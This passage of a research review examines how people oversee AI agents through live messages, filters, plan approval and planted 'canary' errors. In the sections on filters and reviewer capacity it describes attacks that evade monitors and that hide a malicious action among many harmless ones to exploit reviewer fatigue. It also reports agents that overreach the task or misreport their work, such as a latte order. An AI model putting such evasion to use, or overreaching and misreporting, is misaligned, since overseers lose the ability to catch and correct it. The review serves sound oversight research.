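| Agents | A new message every | Unread after 20 minutes | Time until the overseer has checked the newest message |
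|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 seconds | 0 | 7 seconds |
| 2 | 6 seconds | 29 | 3.4 minutes |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 129 | 15 minutes |

Overseers would skip messages rather than work through such a queue. To keep up, they would have to skip one in seven messages with two agents and three in seven with three agents. An overseer who also has other work, and can spare a fifth of their time for a single agent, can check only about a third of its messages.

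An overseer has to stop each error before it does harm, so keeping up with the messages on average isn't enough. The overseer of one agent needs 9 seconds to read a message and click to stop the agent. If the agent deletes a file 3 seconds after announcing it, even a perfectly attentive person is 6 seconds too late. If the agent picks the wrong date and pays seven steps later, the overseer has 84 seconds, which is enough time. But with two agents, an overseer who reads every message in order would miss even that deadline after about eight minutes of work. Live messages can therefore help with errors that take several steps to do harm, but fast, irreversible actions need a pause built into the software.

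A single browsing agent may be slow enough to follow. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent that they could pause or override. On the standard tasks, the agent averaged 7.1 steps in 93 seconds, or about 13 seconds per step.

Systems that divide a job among several agents can produce far more text. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading at 240 words a minute.

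### How long an error stays correctable

*Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and marked three points in each: the decisive error, the step after which the run could no longer recover, and the first outward sign of failure. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, and half had shown an outward sign of failure by about step 16. The typical run lasted 27 steps.

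Within a run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step. (This is consistent with the medians of 7 and 12, because the median gap need not equal the gap between the medians.) At the pace in the example above, an overseer has 12 seconds in one step for a response that takes 9. A backlog of even one or two messages would use up the remaining 3 seconds.

These figures are the best argument for live narration. An overseer who waits for a failed test will usually be too late to save the run, whereas a message at step 7 might reveal the bad assumption roughly nine steps before anything visibly goes wrong. But the researchers identified the decisive errors in runs they knew had failed. Someone watching live doesn't know whether the run will fail, and sees the same step among many others that look equally reasonable.

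The one-step figure may also be too pessimistic for human overseers. A person can often restore the files and start again, so an overseer who steps in too late to save the run may lose only the time spent on it.

### Text in one panel, actions in the other

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked 22 people to supervise Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors into a choice, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others by watching a recording, with its text in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the recording. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping it as an objection.

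According to the paper's text, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. In its results table, however, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in only ten tasks, equally often in four (all at 100%) and less often in two. Averaged over the tasks, 85% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 72% of people working alone.

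Much of this improvement probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues had earlier run Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On the first 11, a supervisor could do well by leaving the agent alone. The five where Operator would normally ask are a better test of the supervisor:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
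|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% |

Supervisors still did better than people working alone on four of these five, although each percentage comes from only about a dozen people. This was largely because they were cautious and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They therefore avoided the manipulation without identifying it. Every task contained a manipulation, so the study could not measure false alarms, and someone who skipped every recording would have scored very well.

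Participants noticed slightly fewer manipulations when they supervised the agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, assuming every answer is independent. The interviews are more convincing, because several participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the site and realised they might be too small.

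Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. It saves effort, which is why people delegate shopping, and it does no harm when the agent has chosen well. But it makes errors very hard to catch when the evidence is in something the agent passed over. Step messages could make the tunnelling worse, since they are nearly all about what the agent selected. The experiment can't show whether they do, because every supervisor saw the same kind of text.

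Eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons because the text did not give them. One assumed the agent had bought a product because it was the cheapest. But participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it.

Watching a recording is easier than real supervision in one respect, because viewers can pause it without disrupting any work. It may also feel less important, since they can't change what the agent did.

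*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) reports the same difficulty with agents that people had configured themselves. Seven participants struggled to follow the web page and the agent's messages at the same time. One said the hardest part was "just trying to keep up".

In the same study, a participant asked for a large latte. The agent put a medium one in the basket but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large. A user could have seen the mistake by spending those few seconds on the page instead of on the text, which would have falsely reassured them. Most participants relied mainly on the text. When an overseer doesn't have time to both read the narration and check the result, narration can be worse than none, because reading it takes time away from checking.

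### Preventing errors and catching them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' ability to correct such actions, once visible, as much.

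The researchers conclude from participants' accounts that people needed a way to intervene and also had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

Prevention is valuable even if supervision gets no better. Suppose, for example, that an agent takes 20 problematic actions in 100 tasks and users correct 30% of them, leaving 14 uncorrected. If planning halves the number of problematic actions and users still correct 30%, only 7 remain. Without a plan, users would have to correct 65% of the original 20 to get the same result.

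This is an argument for reporting before the work starts rather than for running commentary. A plan lets the user supply missing information or rule out a bad approach without time pressure. It doesn't help much with problems that neither the user nor the agent could foresee, such as a misleading web page, and the user may approve a bad plan. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users.

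### An agent that stops at every step

Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses after each step to give the user a chance to respond. It explains what it has done, highlights the affected cells and shows the formula. The user can ask a question, correct that one step, or try an alternative and compare the outcomes.

In a preliminary study with eight people, very small steps felt wordy and disrupted the work, while steps that combined too many operations were hard to check. PISTA therefore stops only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups the minor operations needed for each change.

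Sixteen people then used both PISTA and an ordinary agent of equivalent capability. Sabouri and colleagues report that taking part in each step helped people understand the task and catch errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would not have revealed. Participants also felt they shared ownership of the result. The finding about errors is plausible for spreadsheets in particular, because if a formula leaves out the last row of a table, the omission is much easier to see while the range is highlighted than in a finished column of totals.

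PISTA removes the timing problem, so these results apply more to users taking part in the work than to users reading messages that scroll past. PISTA's users also got explanations, formulas, pauses and better tools for making corrections, and any of these could have helped them find errors.

The preliminary study suggests that some difficulties remain even when an agent waits for the user. Five of the eight participants hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later ones. All eight were often unsure what to question and wanted something like a second pair of eyes. One noted that the agent didn't explain why it had chosen one option over others. PISTA's follow-up questions and alternative versions were meant to address these problems.

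The benefit may also not last. After clicking through hundreds of correct steps, a user may start pressing the continue button out of habit, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. A short study of people using a new tool is unlikely to reveal this.

### What prompts people to intervene

Guo and colleagues asked the participants in their browsing study why they had stepped in. Some had corrected a mistake, such as a click on the wrong element, or helped an agent that kept repeating a failed action. Others took over because the agent could not handle a menu or a captcha. A few stopped the agent to prevent a mistake, especially one they could not undo. They did this mostly on tasks they had already had to repeat.

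Users also stepped in over preferences they had not expressed. For example, people who asked the agent to buy toothpaste did not realise they cared about the brand until they saw what it was choosing. Counting caught errors would miss this benefit of live supervision, because the agent had followed its instructions. A closing summary could also reveal the wrong brand, but perhaps only after the purchase.

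Most of these triggers, such as a loop or a captcha, attract attention on their own. The dataset records when people intervened, but not the errors they let through. The paper's figures for how often people intervened are also unreliable, because it reports a total of 1,476 human steps while its averages per task imply only about 500.

The 20 participants fell into four groups. The first seldom intervened at all. The second also seldom intervened, but when they did, they tended to do so late and finish the task themselves. The third intervened often, also rather late, and frequently returned control to the agent. Only the fourth tended to make early, brief corrections and then let the agent continue. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but the differences suggest that averages across users could be misleading. A message at the third step could help someone in the fourth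 group but not someone who only checks near the end.

*SWE-chat* records a case in which a user asked a coding agent to update a README file, the text that introduces a program to its users. When the agent started running installation commands, the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The user could recognise this mistake without understanding the commands, because installing software is clearly different from editing a text file. Errors that look like the requested work are much harder to recognise quickly.

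Experts can sometimes spot such errors by choosing what to watch. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on data about walking fruit flies. One task was to label when a leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first checked a simple graph of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they did not, the analysis had already gone wrong. This check takes only a glance and does not depend on the agent's account of its work.

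Even this check can miss mistakes. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error and the graph still looks right. Narration might expose the mistake if it mentioned that data was passing between languages, but only to someone who knew why that was risky.

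### How many people watch

All of this assumes that somebody is watching. The experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues sometimes monitored agents in real time, but they also limited what an agent could do before it started, worked out plans with it, and reviewed its output afterwards. Of these, only real-time monitoring needs live messages.

Checking at the end is common elsewhere too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of software practitioners said they check the result once the agent has finished. Several interviewees skipped or gave up on the reasoning an agent displayed because there was too much of it or it took too much attention. The biology laboratory did not watch its agents continuously either, but it was comparing them under fixed conditions, which is easier to do from records.

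Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and heard similar accounts. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another gave the agent a task, did something else and returned to inspect what it had built. Others said they exchanged many messages with an AI but paid attention only to whether the final result worked, so a user who is actively messaging an AI may not be supervising it much.

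It is often sensible to do something else while an agent works, but *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes waits that are long enough to be tedious but too short for the user to start another task. It argues that existing oversight tools are generally designed for users with the time and motivation for a deliberate inspection, whereas these waits are brief and unpredictable. It also cites a study in which wordy reasoning impaired users' performance and left them poor judges of how well they had done.

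Users disagree about what they want to see. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 users, some preferred to see only the final output, while others wanted progress updates for oversight and confidence. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and many had trouble recovering from it. Participants in *ReUseIt* (2025) asked for commentary while the page was changing, and one wanted visible confirmation that the agent had done what it said. Visible confirmation is more useful than commentary alone for catching errors, because it would let the user check the commentary.

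### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in an agent's work, shown its live messages to only some overseers, and compared how many errors each group stopped. The closest studies each lack an essential part of this design. Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects in code but gave everyone the same replies from the agent. Tang and colleagues put a trap in every task, but used recordings and did not vary the text. Chen and colleagues used a live environment, but compared whole strategies, so their results do not isolate the effect of messages.

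*Morae* (2025) tested an agent that gives spoken feedback at every step. Participants rated their awareness of its actions at 6.2 on average, compared with 4.9 for Operator, and their awareness of results at 6.4, compared with 4.6. The spoken feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the agents differed in other ways. The ratings also measure how aware people felt, so someone who was mistaken could still give a high rating, as the person who believed that a third item was in the shopping cart presumably would have.

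A direct test would show every group the same runs at natural speed. It would include many correct runs and give at least some overseers other work to do. One group should see a plain, software-generated record of events. Otherwise, a benefit from having any information could be mistaken for a benefit from the agent's own words.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose overseers stop 40% of errors without narration and 55% with it, which would be a large improvement. If each person faces one planted error, an experiment needs about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The studies of live supervision described here each had 16 to 48 participants in total.

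A realistic test needs many participants, most of whom see no serious error. Researchers would need fewer people if they planted several errors in each session, but people seem to stay more alert when errors are common. The results would therefore apply less well to ordinary use, where an agent may work correctly for hours before it makes a serious mistake. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts had 1,053 testers and one dangerous command per session, so at least one developer has already run a study on the necessary scale.

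## Which forms of reporting do better

When an agent sends a message at every step, the overseer has to find the few that matter. Designers have proposed several alternatives, and each should improve particular stages in the process that leads from an accurate report to a timely intervention.

| Design | What the overseer gets | Links it should strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Exception reports | A message only when something seems wrong or needs a decision | Noticing |
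| Separate automated check | Only the actions that other software finds suspicious | Accuracy, noticing |
| Plan approval | The proposed approach, before work starts | Recognising, acting in time |
| Assumptions and unmet requirements | What the agent guessed or left undone | Accuracy, recognising |
| Varied appearance | A serious message that looks unlike the routine ones | Noticing |
| Cognitive forcing | A question or a wait before the agent's answer | Recognising |
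| Planted errors | An occasional deliberate mistake | Noticing, recognising |

### Reporting only exceptions

The simplest exception reports follow fixed rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read logs and documentation freely. By default they can also change files in the user's own project, but they must ask before submitting a workflow. The user gets few requests, and most concern steps with real consequences. But because the rules are based on the type of action, the user won't be alerted when an agent reads the wrong file.

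Other products let the agent decide when to ask for human input. In Microsoft's computer-use tool, the agent contacts a designated person when it needs confirmation or more information. This works when the agent is uncertain, but not when it makes an error without detecting it.

The external alarm built by Kumar and colleagues doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty, but it caught only 42% of failures, so an overseer who treats the absence of an alarm as proof of success will miss the other 58%. At the rates they reported, runs with no alarm succeeded about 87% of the time, compared with 80% of all runs.

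An overseer who receives an exception report may lack the context to judge it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), one participant said of confirming results only at the end, "I don't know which step to check."

The message can supply some of that context. Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action and recipient, and the combined consequence of the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the user reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. Each claim in the prompt links to recorded events.

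The 20 people who used this prompt rejected 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of legitimate ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. The group that saw the same facts as a chronological log had a d′ of about 1.6 and took longer to decide (a median of 39 seconds, compared with 33). The improvement is uncertain, because the interval for the difference in unsafe approvals runs from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. The new prompt did not improve results when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

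Rules that have an agent ask before dangerous actions also fail to cover users' preferences. Operator asked before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but Tang and colleagues found that participants were frustrated when it chose among several acceptable options without asking them.

### Letting separate software choose what people see

A separate check reviews every action and sends only the suspicious ones to a person. It can use its own records, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's statements, which may be false.

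Yan's experiment tested such a filter with 44 of its participants. A language model reviewed the 18 actions in advance, let 8 run and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. But participants still had to see a reason to refuse those seven, and they approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Removing eight harmless prompts evidently did not make people stricter, although a session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. The filter did cut decision time from 142 seconds to 120, and slightly more of the required actions went ahead.

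Real filters also miss things. The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' prompt flagged 107 of 120 violations in a test and 5 of 120 legitimate actions. If people rejected flagged requests at the same rates as in the user study, the monitor and the person together would stop

0.89 × 0.76 = 68%

of violations and less than 1% of legitimate actions. People who read the full log for every request caught about the same share of violations, but they also rejected 12.5% of legitimate requests.

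However, blocking everything the monitor flagged would stop 89% of violations, so letting a person overrule it allows more violations through. Giving a person the final say is still worthwhile if false alarms cause serious problems or the monitor is unsure. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and they suggest sending those cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

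The strongest objection to filters is that the overseer never sees what they miss. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the monitor caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but 75% when the attacks were adapted to it. A reviewer would have had no sign of the additional misses.

Checking a random sample of unflagged steps would reveal the errors a flag misses, but slowly. In the earlier example, the flag catches 90% of the 5 wrong steps in a run of 1,000, which leaves an average of half an error per run among the unflagged steps. Someone who inspects 5% of those steps will find an error about once in 40 runs. A company with thousands of runs can learn from these checks, but a single user can't.

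Developers can also test filters on known cases. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent did not show its user, and whether they can point to the evidence.

### Why asking more often can catch less

Someone must also decide how many actions the filter should refer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as a budget that each request uses up. In this model, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests have come before it. For request number n, it is

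r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

C, the reviewer's capacity, is the number of requests they can judge perfectly. After that, their reliability drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every danger in the first 25 requests, has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th, and has a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly among the requests. The table applies Turan's formula, with a capacity of 25, to three invented filter settings.

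| Actions referred | Dangerous actions among them | Reviewer's average reliability | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Referring every action to the reviewer catches the fewest dangerous ones. Compared with the middle setting, it adds 60 requests to include one more dangerous one, and the extra requests use up attention the reviewer needs for the other nine dangerous actions.

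The result depends on the filter being better than chance. If it picked 40 actions at random, on average four would be dangerous and the reviewer would catch 3.8 of them. Asking about everything would then be better.

Turan applied the formula to risk scores for 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best setting referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while referring everything let 57% through. Attackers could exploit the same weakness by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones. When the filter referred 88% of harmless actions, surrounding the malicious action with 50 harmless actions gave it a 40% chance of approval. The attack began to work only at about 100 harmless actions when the filter referred 26% of them.

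Turan's results come from a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed the shape and speed of the decline, and that reviewers start out perfect and never recover. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If real reviewers start out that poor, reducing the number of requests will help much less than the model suggests. Turan proposes measuring the decline in real reviewers next.

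### Approving the plan and checking at milestones

Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one larger decision before the work starts. People seem to use it to reject work they don't want, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts. Chen and colleagues found fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies.

The main drawback is that people have to read carefully at the start, which they may not do. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied agents as everyday assistants and found that some participants overlooked errors in plans they could have corrected. It warns that a plausible plan may also lead people to trust what the agent does afterwards.

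A sound plan doesn't show how the agent carried it out. Passi and Singh call this the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can fail when it turns a goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions. Approving the plan guards against only the first kind of failure.

Checks during the work can cover the second. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules these checks to minimise the total time a task takes, including time spent finding and repairing errors. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Say that a check takes c seconds, each step takes t seconds and goes wrong with probability q, and the agent must redo everything from the error to the next check. Checking every n steps then costs about

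c ÷ n + q × t × n ÷ 2

seconds per step, which is lowest when n = √(2c ÷ (q × t)). For a 10-second check, 20-second steps and a 12.5% error rate, the best interval is about three steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it is about 14. This counts only time, so an irreversible action would still need its own check.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who corrected a simulated agent's mistakes in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had only the latest steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

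The experiment measured time, not the share of errors caught. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had more reason to look carefully than most users do.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of delegation going wrong, recommends arranging an agent's actions by the user's goals and sub-goals rather than in time order. An agent booking museum tickets, for example, would report the date it chose under "Saturday visit", where a Sunday ticket would look out of place. The recommendation is plausible, but it is based on users' complaints, not an experiment.

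### Showing what is missing and what is serious

An update can also list the agent's assumptions and the requirements it has not met. Such lists looked promising in the Magentic-UI studies, but they also raised people's confidence in wrong answers, perhaps because they included ticks beside requirements the agent claimed to have met. Leaving out those requirements would remove the ticks, but an empty list could be just as reassuring.

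Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that software could automate the lists by predicting the requirements during planning and having automated judges track them. They warn that these judges might make mistakes too, so researchers would have to test the finished system separately.

Varying the appearance of important messages should slow habituation, as it did with security warnings. An agent's routine steps could appear in small grey text, while a request to delete data fills the panel and requires a different response. This is easy to build, but the system must first identify which messages are serious, and any error it misses will appear in small grey text. Researchers do not seem to have tested the idea on agents' messages. It would also not help users who notice a warning but don't understand it.

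### Making people think before they agree

A cognitive forcing function makes a person think before they can see or accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these. Online participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

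In the three cognitive forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. In the comparison conditions, they either saw the advice and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
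|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance on the AI but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its advice still did far better than those who were forced to think. Forcing also did not significantly improve performance across all questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without, so forcing probably also made people doubt some good advice. With an agent that is right 99% of the time, even a small drop in performance when it is right could outweigh the benefit of catching its errors, unless those errors are very serious.

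Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Average preference was only slightly lower with forcing (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78). The difference was significant only among people who enjoy demanding thinking, who rated the forcing designs 3.44 and the others 3.75. These people also benefited most from forcing. A developer who relied on users' preferences to choose a design might well drop the one that helped them catch more errors.

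An agent could ask a forcing question as simple as which day the user wants, just before it pays for the tickets. Like a pilot's call-out, this makes people produce the information themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking at high-stakes moments what assumption an approval rests on. Such questions take time and would probably become routine if they appeared often, so they suit a few decisions better than a long series of steps.

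### Planting errors to test attention

A deployer can check whether an overseer is still attentive by inserting a known mistake into the agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, change duties or be retrained.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the planted defect). Watching people work is not enough to establish effective oversight, because someone can score well on the first two measures without finding and fixing the defect.

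A planted error must be believable to be a useful test. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used AI-written plans with a missing step, unnecessary steps or steps in the wrong order, and avoided mistakes too obvious to require thought. The error must also be harmless if the overseer approves it. Anthropic ensured this in its permission-prompt experiment by changing only the text of the prompt.

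A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's hit rate. Someone who catches 5 out of 10 could have a true hit rate anywhere between about 24% and 76%. This is enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, but not to rank colleagues. Adding ten planted errors to a run with five real ones also triples the error rate. This may keep people alert, but the test would then overstate how well they do when no errors are planted.

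Mitchell and colleagues propose canaries for overseers but report no trial of them. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge performance, and overseers might learn to pass the test instead of supervising well.

### Better tools or different working conditions

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools, such as explanations, reasoning traces and audit logs, are not enough to solve the problem. They agree that tools are part of the solution, and several of their own proposals are tools, such as reviewing related actions in batches. But they argue that explanations can be wrong, and that using them takes the same judgement that prolonged use of agents weakens. They add that an interface cannot fully make up for overlong sessions or an overseer who lacks the expertise for the job.

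They therefore want organisations to schedule breaks and have overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also want organisations to keep approval decisions away from people who benefit from quick approval, and to stop rewarding sheer volume of output. The Social Science Research Council's summary of Passi and Singh's laboratory study likewise rejects treating oversight as an individual user's burden. Passi co-wrote both works, so this is not independent support.

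Better measurements support the case for tools. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions without asking anyone, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Anthropic's classifier also blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers rejected. But in both cases software made the decision instead of a person. Where people still decided, the gains were smaller or absent. Yan's participants, for example, approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a perfect filter had flagged for them.

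That result doesn't show that organisational measures would have worked better. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so breaks and rotation would have made little difference, though training in what counts as overreach might have helped. Mitchell and colleagues base their proposals on earlier research into automation, not on trials with people who supervise agents. Their argument is most convincing for long shifts and tight deadlines, which short experiments with volunteers leave out.

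The answer also depends on who the overseer is. Someone buying museum tickets at home has no employer to arrange shifts or training, so they have to rely on the product's design. A company can arrange shifts and training, and some of the tools are of little use without its involvement. For example, random audits need many runs, and detecting a missed canary helps only if a manager can give the overseer a break. Researchers could measure how much working conditions add by giving two groups of professional reviewers the same interface and planted errors, and limiting the length of shifts in only one group.
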